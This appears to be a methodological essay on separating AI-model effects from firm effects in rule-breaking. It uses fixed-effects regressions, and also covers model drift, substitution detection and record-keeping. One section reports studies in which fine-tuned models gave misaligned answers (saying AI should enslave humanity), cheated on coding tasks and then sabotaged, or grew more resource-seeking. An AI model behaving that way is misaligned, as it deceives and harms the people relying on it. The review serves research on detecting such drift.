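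In the earlier version, Dimmock and colleagues also randomly reassigned advisers to branches of the merged firm 5,000 times, and no reassignment produced an effect even half as large as the real one. They also checked whether weak controls at the new branch could explain the effect. Advisers from the acquired firm usually move into the acquirer's branches, so weak controls there should affect them much more than the acquirer's own advisers, whose controls probably stay the same, but the effect was similar for both groups. Misconduct by supervisors didn't explain the effect either.

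An adviser's own record also predicted misconduct. Among advisers who had committed misconduct in the three years before the merger, 15.2% did so again in the three years after, compared with 1.7% of the others. The pattern held when Dimmock and colleagues compared advisers within the same firm. They did not try to estimate how much misconduct was due to the person and how much to the workplace, but their results suggest that an adviser has a lasting tendency toward misconduct and that coworkers can add to it.

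Mergers are not random: Klement's *Ethical firms are more likely to merge* summarises research by Tookes and Yimfor which found that merger activity is related to misconduct. This is a smaller problem when comparing branches of the same firm, because the comparison removes anything that affects the whole firm. It would still matter if firms chose their partners because of the records of particular branches.

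The American Association for Physician Leadership's *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* estimates that each case of misconduct leads to another 0.59 cases through its influence on colleagues. It adds that honest employees rarely improve dishonest ones.

Co-worker influence is a serious problem for a fixed-effects design. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) lists individual characteristics, co-worker influence and firm-level effects as separate causes of advisers' misconduct, but a regression with one constant for each person and one for each firm has no term for co-workers. If a dishonest adviser corrupts the rest of the office, the regression will attribute much of the extra misconduct to the firm, underestimating the harm the adviser does and overestimating the harm from the firm's incentives.

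### Firms that mix AI agents and staff

The same error could occur at a lender where agents and loan officers work side by side. Suppose agents approve 60 of every 100 loans and staff approve the other 40. On their own, the staff would break a rule in 4% of their loans, but their rate rises to 7% because they see agents using model X approve weak applications without consequences. The lender then replaces X with Y. The table shows what happens if the staff return to their old standards and if they don't.

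| Situation | Agents' breach rate | Staff's breach rate | Breaches per 100 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10% | 7% | 8.8 |
| Model Y, staff recover | 5% | 4% | 4.6 |
| Model Y, staff keep the habit | 5% | 7% | 5.8 |

If the staff recover, the lender's total falls by 4.2 points, 3 from the agents' loans and 1.2 from the staff's. If the staff keep the habit, the total falls by only 3, and the remaining 1.2 is counted as part of the lender's effect even though model X caused it. A researcher who used the staff as a comparison group, because nobody replaced them, would get a worse estimate if the staff recover. The agents' rate would fall by 5 points and the staff's by 3, so the comparison would show an improvement of only 2.

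The adviser study covers only people, so its 37% is not an estimate for AI agents. Dimmock and colleagues suggest that advisers may learn from colleagues that misconduct pays and how to avoid detection, or may conform to the norms of the office. Loan officers could learn the same things from an agent's approvals, but they may feel less need to conform to a program. The effect among advisers was also stronger between people of similar age or the same ethnicity, which is another reason to expect less influence between people and software. Staff could also influence agents, if the agents consult old loan files that contain the staff's shortcuts. Agents may influence one another too, and Luo, Mao and colleagues varied the conduct of fellow agents as one of the pressures in the *Workerville* simulation.

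Researchers could look for this spread by adapting the merger design. If a lender installs agents using model X in some branches and model Y in others, the staff in all of them answer to the same head office. Before the agents arrive, researchers would collect each model's record from other lenders. They would then test whether staff who work beside the model with the worse record begin to break more rules. This works only if the lender did not assign the models according to how the branches were already changing.

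The researcher also needs to know who made each decision. Molitor had a similar problem, because a mover's patients might have received the procedure on another specialist's advice. Looking only at patients who saw one cardiologist does not fully solve this, since the first doctor's choices may determine whether a second becomes involved. Molitor therefore also looked at days when only one cardiologist was admitting patients at the hospital, and the estimate changed little. An agent may likewise pass difficult applications to staff, so the loans it handles alone are not a fair sample. Loans it processes at night, when no staff are available, would be a better sample, as long as it can't hold difficult cases until morning.

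A lender choosing between models needs the total change, including any change in its staff's conduct, while a developer trying to find out what its model does needs the breach rate on the loans the agents handled themselves.

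## The equation for AI models and firms

Both of those figures come from one lender. To work out how much of a lender's breach rate belongs to its model, a researcher needs records from many firms and one equation that covers them all. Bertrand and Schoar's equation had constants for firms and for executives, and the version for AI puts models in the executives' place:

y(f, m, t) = ψ(f) + α(m) + τ(t) + βX(f, t) + ε(f, m, t)

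Here y measures the conduct of firm f using model m in period t, such as its rule violations per 1,000 decisions. The constant ψ is the firm effect, and the constant α is the model effect. The other terms have the same meaning as in Bertrand and Schoar's equation. The period effect τ would absorb the effect of a new regulation on all firms. X contains the controls, such as the difficulty of a firm's loan applications, and ε is the error.

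The equation comes from *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms* (Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis, 1999), which split the pay of more than a million French workers into a part for the worker and a part for the employer. The paper found that differences between workers explained about 90% of the pay gaps between industries, so high-paying industries mostly employed people who would have earned well elsewhere. Statisticians had used similar equations for decades. *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (Abowd and McKinney, 2023) traces them to dairy farming, where one constant was for the cow and the other was for the bull that fathered her.

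If model B passes more of the difficult applications to staff than model A does, B partly determines how difficult its remaining applications are, and controlling for that difficulty would remove part of B's effect. Measuring difficulty before the agent sees the file avoids this. The errors must also be unrelated to which firms use which models and when. Abowd and colleagues adopted this assumption even though they called its failure "clearly an important problem".

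### An example with two firms and two models

Suppose firm 1 uses model A for six months and then changes to model B, while firm 2 uses model A all year. The table gives violations per 1,000 decisions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 10 | 16 |
| Firm 2 | 30 | never used |

Model B is worse than model A, since firm 1's violations rose by 6 when it changed from A to B. B looks better in the second half of the year, when firm 1 has 16 violations with B and firm 2 has 30 with A, only because firm 1 is more careful. When both firms used A, firm 1 had 20 fewer violations than firm 2.

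Averaging over firms does not solve the problem. If each pairing counts once, A averages 20 violations and B averages 16. Abowd and colleagues derived the bias that results when a regression leaves out one set of constants. Here, leaving out firm effects makes each model's estimate equal its own effect plus the average effect of the firms that used it, weighted by how long each firm used it. If A's own effect is 0, its estimate is 0 plus the average of 10 and 30, which is 20. B's estimate is its own effect of 6 plus an average firm effect of 10, which is 16.

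The equation also predicts that firm 2 would have 36 violations if it adopted model B. The model and firm effects are added together, so the gap between the models is the same at every firm. The prediction fails if a model's effect depends on the firm. Something similar may happen with coding agents. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that the order of the agents reversed between two models, but treats this as a pattern to test.

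The prediction also depends on the scale. Wage studies use logarithms, which turn equal percentage changes into equal steps. On that scale, B produces 1.6 times as many violations as A, so firm 2 would have 48 with B. The records in the table fit both versions equally well, and only a firm like firm 2 using model B could show which is closer.

Firm 2 kept the same model, so the change in its violation rate gives the period effect. If that rate had risen from 30 to 33 in the second half of the year, the equation would attribute 3 of firm 1's 6 extra violations to the period and only 3 to model B.

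With thousands of firms, a computer can find the constants by taking averages in turn, a method that Bonhomme and colleagues describe in their users' guide. Leaving out period effects and using one record for each pairing, the steps are:

1. Set both model effects to 0. Firm 1's effect is then its average rate, 13, and firm 2's is 30.
2. Subtract the firm effects from the records and average what is left for each model. This gives −1.5 for A and 3 for B, a gap of 4.5.
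3. Subtract these model effects from the records, recalculate the firm effects, and then the model effects. The gap between the models is now about 5.6.
4. Repeat until the numbers stop changing. The next gap is 5.9, and it settles at 6.

### Models resemble banks more than employers

A worker usually has one job at a time, but a firm can use several AI models in the same month and each model can serve many firms. Bank lending has the same structure. *How Much Do Idiosyncratic Bank Shocks Affect Investment?* (Amiti and Weinstein, 2018) studies loans to every listed Japanese firm from 1990 to 2010. Because firms borrowed from several banks at once, the paper could estimate one constant for each bank and one for each firm in every year. A firm's constant fell when it borrowed less from all its banks, and a bank's constant fell when it lent less to all its customers.

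Similarly, with AI, a separate constant for each model in each month would show whether a model's conduct had changed for all its users at once, perhaps because of an unannounced update. A separate constant for each firm in each month would account for a firm softening its targets just as it adopts a new model. If the firm runs the old and new models in the same month, the softer targets affect both, so the difference between the models remains.

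The second approach works only for firms that use at least two models at once. Amiti and Weinstein note that if each firm borrowed from only one bank, nobody could separate the two kinds of shock. The firm must also divide the work between its models without regard to difficulty. If it gives the new model only simple applications, that model will look better than it is.

Amiti and Weinstein also found that shocks to individual banks explained 30–40% of the fluctuations in total lending and investment, because Japanese lending was so concentrated that trouble at one large bank did not average out. AI use may be similarly concentrated. If so, a fault in one popular model could raise the violation rate of a whole industry, even if model effects explain little of the difference between firms.

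*Agent psychometrics* (2026) has already made a similar split for AI capabilities, dividing a coding agent's ability into a part for the model and a part for the scaffold (the prompts, tools and software around the model). The data covered 38 models in 112 combinations with scaffolds. The estimated model abilities had a correlation of 0.974 with estimates from tests in which every model used the same scaffold. The researchers caution that this close match may be partly because each model had only about three scaffolds on average. The study measured success at tasks, so it does not show that rule-breaking can be divided as neatly.

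### Which models and firms the records can compare

A researcher can compare models A and C through model B, even if no firm has used both A and C. If firm 1's violations rose by 6 when it changed from A to B, and firm 3's fell by 4 when it changed from B to C, then C is worse than A by 2 violations.

A connected set is a group of firms and models linked by chains of use. To find one, the researcher starts with one model, adds every firm that has used it, then adds every other model those firms have used, and continues until there is nothing left to add. A bank that has only used a model it built itself and shares with nobody stays outside the set, and the researcher can't use its records to separate the model's effect from the bank's.

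In wage data, many employers fall outside the largest connected set. *How Much Should we Trust Estimates of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting?* (Bonhomme, Holzheu and colleagues, 2022) found that this set contained only 34% of American firms but 93% of workers. A study of AI should lose fewer firms, because one popular model connects all the firms that use it, even if none of them ever changes models. But two models can be compared only if at least one firm has used both, or if a chain of other firms and models links them.

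A connected set can still have parts that are joined by only a few firms. Jochmans and Weidner (2016), in *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data*, showed how the structure of such a network affects the accuracy of the estimates. Suppose 500 firms use only models that run on their own servers, another 500 use only models that run in the cloud, and two firms have switched from one kind to the other. Every comparison between the two kinds of model then depends on those two firms, however many decisions the others record.

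Within a connected set, the researcher still has to choose a zero point, a step called normalisation. Suppose that setting model A's effect to 0 makes B's effect 6, firm 1's 10 and firm 2's 30. Setting B's effect to 0 instead makes A's −6, firm 1's 16 and firm 2's 36. Both choices give the same violation rates and the same gaps between models. The zero point therefore needs to be reported with any table of model effects, and a model with an effect of 0 isn't necessarily harmless.

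### How much variation comes from models and how much from firms

Researchers often want to know how much of the overall variation in conduct comes from each source. After they remove the period effects and controls, the variance of the violation rates divides into four parts:

Var(y) = Var(ψ) + Var(α) + 2Cov(ψ, α) + Var(ε)

The covariance term measures sorting. It is positive if firms with high violation rates tend to use the worse models, and negative if they tend to use the better ones. The table shows how much sorting matters in an industry where half the firms are like firm 1 and half are like firm 2, with no random error.

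| Who uses which model | Violation rates | Firms' part | Models' part | Sorting | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of firm use A and B equally | 10, 16, 30, 36 | 100 | 9 | 0 | 109 |
| Firms like firm 1 use A, the rest use B | 10, 36 | 100 | 9 | 60 | 169 |
| Firms like firm 1 use B, the rest use A | 16, 30 | 100 | 9 | −60 | 49 |

The firms and models are identical in all three rows, but the firms' share of the variance is 92% in the first and 59% in the second. In the third it is over 200%, because the better model offsets part of the difference between firms. A share describes one industry at one time, and it will change as firms change models.

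The choice of model can matter even when models account for a small share of the variance. In the first row, that share is only 8%, but switching from model A to model B increases firm 1's violations by 60%.

### Limited mobility bias

These shares are also easy to get wrong. Suppose all employers pay equally well, but a researcher estimates each employer's effect from two or three workers who moved. Some employers will seem to pay more than others by chance, and the variance of the estimates will be well above the true value of zero. This bias arises because calculating a variance squares the errors, so overestimates and underestimates both add to it instead of canceling out as they do in an average.

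This is the limited mobility bias that Metcalfe and colleagues suspected among store managers, and it usually also biases the covariance downwards. It does not bias the individual effects, so an estimate that model B is worse than model A by 6 may be imprecise, but limited mobility will not make it systematically too high or too low.

Bonhomme, Holzheu and colleagues measured the bias by discarding data. In a sample of Swedish firms with at least 15 movers each, and 45 on average, they estimated that employers accounted for 6% of the variance in earnings. When they randomly removed 80% of the movers and kept the same firms, the estimate rose to 13%. In American data covering six years, the uncorrected share was 12%, and two different corrections reduced it to 5% and 6%. Correction changed the estimates of sorting even more, from negative in three of the five countries they studied to positive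 in all five.

Shorter records made the bias worse. The uncorrected American share rose to 16% with three years of data and to more than 20% with two, while the corrected estimates hardly changed. A study of AI models would probably have short records too, because developers replace their models often.

The simplest correction estimates how noisy a typical record is and subtracts the variance that this noise would create. It assumes that all records are equally noisy, which is unlikely if some firms make a million decisions a month and others a few hundred. Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten (2019), in *Leave-out estimation of variance components*, developed a correction without this assumption:

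1. Remove one record and run the regression on the rest.
2. Use the result to predict the missing record, and calculate the gap between the record and the prediction.
3. Multiply the gap by the record itself. The record's own error appears in both numbers, while the prediction's error comes from other records, so on average the product equals the variance of the record's own error.
4. Repeat for every record, work out how much all this noise adds to the variance of the effects, and subtract it.

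In Italian wage data, the employers' share was 20% without correction, 16% with the simple correction and 13% with this one. The method requires every effect to remain estimable after any one record is removed, so it excludes firms that depend on a single link. Its estimates are also wrong if errors persist from one record to the next. Kline and colleagues therefore left out all of a worker's records at an employer together, and a study of AI could do the same with all of a firm's records with a model.

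Another approach estimates fewer separate constants. Bonhomme, Holzheu and colleagues sorted employers into ten groups with similar pay and estimated how the effects varied within and between groups. Abowd and McKinney recommend a method that pulls each noisy estimate towards the average. It can also produce estimates for firms outside the connected set, but comparing them with firms inside it requires assuming that the two sets of firms are alike.

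For AI, the bias should be small for models and larger for firms. Firms take the place of workers in the equation because they move between models, and models take the place of employers. If 2,000 firms each change models once among 20 models, the average model is involved in 200 changes, far more than most employers in wage data. A new or specialised model that only three firms have tried would be an exception.

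However, each firm's effect depends mainly on its own record, as each worker's does in a wage study. In the Italian data, the correction reduced the share for workers from 66–88%, depending on the sample, to 50–80%. An AI study that skipped the correction would therefore tend to exaggerate the differences between firms, and readers might attribute these differences to firms' incentives when they are partly noise.

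### A flaw that every model shares

The choice of zero point has a more serious consequence than an awkward table. Both columns below fit the records of firms 1 and 2 exactly.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Firm 2 | 30 | 22 |
| Model A | 0 | 8 |
| Model B | 6 | 14 |

In the first version, model A adds no violations, and firm 1 accounts for all 10 violations per 1,000 decisions that it has with that model. In the second, every model causes at least 8 violations per 1,000 decisions wherever it is used, and firm 1 accounts for only 2 of the 10. More records would not help the researcher choose between the versions, because adding 8 to every model effect and subtracting 8 from every firm effect leaves all the predictions unchanged. If all developers train their models in a way that puts too much weight on meeting targets, the resulting violations will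 appear in the firm effects, or in the period effect if the developers all introduce the flaw in the same month.

Amiti and Weinstein faced the same limit and measured each bank against the median bank. In their example, one bank has a shock of -5% and all the others have a shock of -10%. Their method can't distinguish this from a year in which that bank has a shock of +10% and the others have a shock of +5%.

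A researcher could detect part of a shared flaw by using records of people doing the same work. Suppose firm 1's loan officers broke the rules in 7 of every 1,000 decisions before the firm adopted AI. The researcher can enter the staff in the equation as if they were another model. Per 1,000 decisions, A then breaks the rules in 3 more than the staff, and B in 9 more. If, at many firms, every model did worse than the staff it replaced, the models would probably share a flaw that people have to a lesser degree.

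This changes the baseline from one of the models to human staff, who have faults of their own. The comparison would still miss any weakness that people and models share equally, such as giving way to an impossible target. Human staff also differ between firms in a way that copies of one model do not. Any model will look worse by comparison at a firm with unusually careful loan officers, so the baseline is the average staff of the firms that adopted AI.

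One advantage of records from before adoption is that agents had not yet influenced the staff. But firms often change other things when they adopt AI. They may process more applications, or keep fuller logs that reveal violations they would previously have missed. Either change would raise the number of recorded violations even if conduct stayed the same. Auditing old and new files by the same method would reduce this problem, and comparing these firms with ones that adopted AI later would show what was changing anyway.

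Using decisions that staff make in the same month as the agents avoids most of these changes over time. But the staff may have picked up habits from the agents, and firms tend to give people the harder cases. Randomly assigning applications to staff and agents would solve the second problem but not the first.

### Why the firm effect is not the effect of incentives

Firm 2's 20 extra violations with the same model may come from its sales targets or from any other stable feature of the firm, such as stricter rules or more thorough auditors.

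Researchers can control for targets by adding them to the equation, but only if targets change within firms. If a firm's target never changes, the firm's constant already includes its effect. Suppose firm 2's monthly target is 50% higher than firm 1's. Firm 2 then lowers its target to firm 1's level while keeping model A, and its violations fall from 30 to 24. If nothing else changed, the higher target explains 6 of the 20 violations that separate the firms, and the other 14 have some other cause.

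Besides targets, the researcher would need dated records of bonuses, penalties and the amount of human review, along with the instructions that pass these incentives on to the agents. Firms often change several of these together, and the researcher can then estimate only their combined effect. A change that head office imposes on only some branches would be more informative, because the other branches show what would have happened without it.

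If targets do not change within firms, researchers can compare the estimated firm effects of firms with high and low targets. Kline and colleagues made a similar comparison in the Italian data and found that older workers tended to work for higher-paying employers. Most of the pattern disappeared when they accounted for employer size. Firms with high targets might likewise have more violations because they are larger or serve riskier borrowers.

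Such comparisons also look more precise than they are. The usual standard errors treat the estimated firm effects as independent, but their errors are correlated. If the estimate for model B is too low by 2, the estimate for every firm that used only B will be too high by 2. Kline and colleagues found that the correct standard errors were at least twice as large as the usual ones, and in one case about 24 times as large.

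A researcher who wants to measure the effects of both models and incentives may need to estimate the equation twice. Giving each firm a separate constant for each month keeps changes in targets from distorting the comparison between models, but those constants also absorb the effects of the targets. To measure the effect of a target, the researcher has to use one constant per firm and assume that nothing else relevant changed when the target did.

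## Deciding what counts as the same AI model

The equation has one constant, α, for each model, which stays the same across firms and periods. That makes sense only if all the records marked "model A" come from the same system. But an AI model's name can refer to a company's whole product line, to one fixed version, or to a finished agent with its instructions and tools. A researcher has to choose one of these meanings before estimating the equation.

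### Five levels of identity

The possible definitions are nested, from the broadest to the narrowest:

| Level | Example | What a model effect measures |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Average conduct of all the developer's models that firms use |
| Family | OpenAI's GPT-4 models | Average conduct of successive versions |
| Snapshot | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Conduct of one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training produces |
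| Fine-tuned copy | That snapshot, trained further on one lender's loan files | Conduct of the weights after the lender's extra training |
| Deployed system | The copy with the lender's instructions, tools and other scaffold | Conduct of the whole agent |

A developer effect is the easiest to estimate, because many firms use something from each large developer. But it is an average over the developer's models, so it changes when firms switch between those models, even if the models themselves stay the same. A family effect has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Suppose the model B family has two snapshots. Firms that switch from model A to the older snapshot have 2 more violations per 1,000 decisions, and firms that switch to the newer snapshot have 10 more. If equally many firms make each switch, the family effect is 6, which is wrong for both snapshots.

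Counting each snapshot as a separate model makes the estimates less precise. In the earlier example of 2,000 firms and 20 models, the average model was involved in 200 changes. If each model has five snapshots, the same changes are spread over 100 snapshots, an average of 40 each, and the standard errors are about 2.2 times as large.

If the researcher defines a model more narrowly than a snapshot, they may be unable to compare models across firms. A fine-tuned copy usually belongs to one firm. If every lender uses only its own copies, each lender is a connected set of its own. The researcher can still compare two copies at the same lender, but can't learn how either would behave elsewhere. Deployed systems have the same problem, since most firms write their own prompts. A deployed system is a sensible unit only when a vendor sells the same finished agent to many lenders.

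The choice of level also changes what the firm effect includes. If the unit is the snapshot, the lender's instructions and tools count towards the lender's effect, which is reasonable because the lender chose them. If the unit is the deployed system, an instruction to hit a monthly target becomes part of the "model", and the model effect absorbs one of the incentives that the study is trying to separate from it. This can make a large difference. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) found in *MedicalHarness* that the scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance in outcomes on medical tasks.

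### A bias audit repeated after a year

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provided early evidence that a family name is too coarse to identify a model. The researchers asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 labeled nearly all of them composite, so its accuracy was close to the 50% it would have scored by always giving the same answer. It had also stopped working through the problem in steps, although it was prompted to, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. This looks more like a changed habit than a lost ability. The study compared two dated snapshots, so its results do not show that a single snapshot can change.

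Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested whether an audit of a model still describes it a year later. In the audit, a language model acting as a venture capitalist read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the rest less prestigious universities in the same three countries. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 5,400 calls per run of a model and 248,400 in total.

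By September 2026, three of the four models from the first round were no longer available. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service that Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old identifier, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, and OpenAI has since announced that it will shut down that version in January 2027.

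In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than other founders, a gap of 0.47 standard deviations. A year later, with identical prompts, the gap was about €13,000, or 0.37 standard deviations. The premium for founders with French names over those with white American names fell from 0.30 standard deviations to zero. Facchini tested nine such effects together and found that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005).

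The evidence for any one of these changes is weaker. None was significant in the stricter tests, which allow for the small number of founder names and the number of effects tested. For 2025, Facchini also had a record only of the model the program requested, not of the model the service reported using. A repeat five weeks after the second audit gave a university gap of 0.38, almost the same as before, so chance is not the most likely explanation for the change over the year. But in the same five weeks the gap for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 under an unchanged identifier, and with one repeat per model Facchini could not tell whether that was a lasting change or noise.

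The preference for elite universities persisted in successor models. It appeared in all 16 runs, across five developers, and in October 2026 it was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of six models and six pitches. Its size and form varied, however. DeepSeek's original model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave the ones it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. A researcher who measured only the size of investments would have concluded that the new model was fairer. Three of the four successors ran a year after the originals, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of time.

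This is a real example of a flaw that every model shares. In September 2026 the gap ranged from about €13,000 for GPT-4.1 to about €75,000 for DeepSeek's new model. A fixed-effects study of investment funds could recover the differences between the six models, but the €13,000 or more that all of them added would be counted in the fund effects.

### Version drift, product drift and notice

Facchini uses "version drift" when the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example by altering its safety filters, default settings or hardware. In July 2026, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. "Product drift" means the provider removes the model or points its name at another one. Since October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

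A researcher can handle product drift by starting a new constant on the day of the redirect, since providers usually publish the date. Version drift is harder. OpenAI says that its infrastructure changes a few times a year in ways that can affect a model's output, but Facchini found no document showing that this had happened to GPT-4.1 between the two audits. Nobody could tell from the outputs alone which kind of drift had occurred.

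Providers also promise little warning before they retire a model. For models on general release, OpenAI and Mistral promise six months' notice and Anthropic promises 60 days. Together AI gives two to three weeks, and Google promises no set period for stable versions. But OpenAI and Mistral each gave only three months' notice for the models in the audit. None of the contracts that Facchini read guaranteed a stable model. Many spells with a snapshot in a panel study will therefore last less than a year or two, although retirements also produce the forced switches that such a study needs.

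### Detecting a change from the model's answers

A firm that doesn't learn of a change from its provider may still be able to detect it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical problem of deciding whether two samples come from the same source. Their method works as follows:

1. Send the same prompts several times to a trusted copy of the model and to the service under test. To look for changes over time, use the service's own earlier answers in place of the trusted copy.
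2. Compare answers to the same prompt position by position, and count how often the characters match.
3. Calculate how much less often answers from different sources match than answers from the same source.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two sources many times, and count how often the shuffled answers give a difference as large as the real one.

With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught an altered model about three times in four (median power 77.4%). The alterations included storing the weights at lower precision, which makes a model cheaper to run. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Amazon's service was among those that failed most often, so a lender can't assume that a large supplier runs the original weights.

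Their results also bear on the choice of level. The test always detected a swap between models from different families, but it caught some swaps within the Llama family only about 75% of the time. Models from one family also wrote more alike than models of the same size from different families. This gives some reason to think that models in a family share more than a brand name, although models that write alike may not behave alike.

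Cheaper tests make it possible to monitor a service continuously. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used the probabilities that some services return for the first piece of text in an answer. In laboratory tests, these could reveal a single step of extra training. The researchers checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or roughly one per service every 14 months. A lender that used one model for a year could easily encounter one. However, they found none at OpenAI's 19 services, and 34 of the 37 involved models whose weights anyone can download.

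A later method needs only the model's answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, searched for prompts to which a model gives two different first words about equally often, because even a tiny change in the weights can then make one word more common than the other. Over 23 days they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 services. Together AI's public log confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

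These methods can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. Starting a new constant at every alarm would split a frequently adjusted service into many units with few decisions each. It is better to treat each alarm as a possible break and check whether violation rates changed on that date at the firms using the service.

Substitution is worse than drift because the label may be wrong from the first day. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known models. Of the 24 model services they checked, 11 failed a test that compares a model's answers with the typical answers of known models. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Because an unreliable service could also cause a low score, Zhang and colleagues report evidence of substitution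 only when the answers match those of another specific model.

A dishonest provider could make model substitution harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that send only a random share of requests to the substitute model, or that evade benchmark tests. A lender that tests its supplier should therefore include prompts that look like ordinary loan applications.

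### When fine-tuning changes conduct

A detected change may have no effect on how often a model breaks rules. There is direct evidence, however, that fine-tuning can have broad effects, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews much of it. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humanity. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also engaged in sabotage. Qi and colleagues had already shown that even harmless training examples can weaken a model's safety training. These effects are sometimes small. When Dickson repeated the insecure-code experiment on nine open models in 2025, only 0.68% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.07% before the extra training.

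Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. Training on harmful advice increased the models' tendency to seek resources for themselves and comply with dangerous requests far more than training on correct advice did. One model could reason before answering. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. But when reasoning was switched off, its answers worsened steadily as the harmful share increased. Two lenders could therefore use the same copy and see different conduct because one had turned off reasoning to save money.

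Suppose a lender fine-tunes model A on its past approvals, 8% of which broke a rule, and the copy learns to break the rule too. The lender later replaces the copy with model B, and violations fall. If the researcher has recorded the copy simply as "model A", the regression will treat the improvement as a difference between A and B. Model A will then look worse at every firm that uses it because of one lender's fine-tuning.

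### What a wrong label costs

Firm 1 in the earlier example has 10 violations per 1,000 decisions with model A and 16 with model B, a true gap of 6. Suppose that in a quarter of the periods labelled B, the provider in fact ran A. The average for the periods labelled B is then

0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 10 = 14.5

and the estimated gap is 4.5 instead of 6. If a quarter of the periods labelled A also ran B, the average for A rises to 11.5 and the gap shrinks to 3. In general,

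estimated gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

where *a* is the share of periods labelled A that ran B, and *b* is the share of periods labelled B that ran A. More records with the same error rate would not help.

The regression attributes the violations missing from B's estimated effect to firms that labelled B correctly. Suppose a third firm is as careful as firm 1 and really did run B all year, so it has 16 violations. If most of the evidence about B comes from firms with the labelling error, B's estimated effect is 4.5, and the third firm's own effect comes out as 11.5 instead of 10. A reader might then look for bad incentives that don't exist. In an industry where every firm uses A and B equally, the error would also reduce the models' part of the variance from 9 to about 5.

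A researcher who knows the error rate can correct for it by dividing 4.5 by 0.75, which gives 6. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a low-cost test of resellers that estimates this rate, the share of requests going to a different model.

Both the formula and the repair assume that the mislabelled periods are otherwise typical. A provider might switch to the cheaper model A when demand is high, which might also be when firm 1 handles its hardest applications. If A's violation rate in those periods were 22, the average for the periods labelled B would be 17.5, and the measured gap of 7.5 would exaggerate the difference between the models.

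### Choosing the level and keeping the record

A reasonable rule is to define a model at the finest level that several firms share and that can be identified from their records. For most lenders, this is the snapshot. A fine-tuned copy needs its own fixed effect, or has to be left out if it belongs to a single firm that has used no other model.

The researcher can then check whether snapshots from the same family differ, and combine them if they are close enough. Failing to find a difference is not enough reason to combine them, because the data may be too noisy to reveal one. Facchini could rule out a change of 0.2 standard deviations in GPT-4.1 for five of the nine effects, but could not rule out a change of 0.1 for any of them.

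The level also depends on the decision the estimate will inform. A lender investigating last year's bad loans needs the effect of the snapshot that approved them. A lender choosing a supplier for the next three years would do better with the model family's average effect and a measure of how much its versions differ, because any one snapshot will soon be gone.

None of this is possible unless firms keep suitable records. For each decision, a firm should store:

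- the model identifier it requested and the one the service returned
- the date and time, and the company that ran the model
- the version and full text of the instructions
- the tools and scaffold, with their version numbers
- the settings, including whether reasoning was on, and the version of any fine-tuned copy

Facchini could show that the prompts had not changed only because the program had saved them in 2025. Identifiers alone are not enough, since the identifier Anthropic's service returned stayed the same while Claude's results shifted. A firm should also send a fixed set of test prompts every week and keep the answers, because nobody can test a model after its developer has retired it.

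## Which firms choose which models

A researcher with good records can see which model a firm used, but not why the firm chose it. Firms don't choose models at random, and their reasons may also affect how they behave. Depending on the reason, the estimate of a model's effect can be unbiased or biased enough to have the wrong sign.

### Three reasons for a choice

Some lenders are consistently lax, setting high targets every year, and may also prefer model A, perhaps because it is cheap. This doesn't bias the model effect, because the firm effect absorbs whatever is constant about a lender. The preference matters only if it is so strong that models A and B end up in separate connected sets.

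Other lenders change models when their conduct is about to change anyway. A new chief executive may set a growth target and bring in a favourite supplier. After a scandal, a lender may replace its model and double its human reviews in the same month. The firm effect captures only what stays constant at a firm, so the regression attributes the consequences of these events to the new model. Exogenous mobility is economists' term for the assumption that this does not happen.

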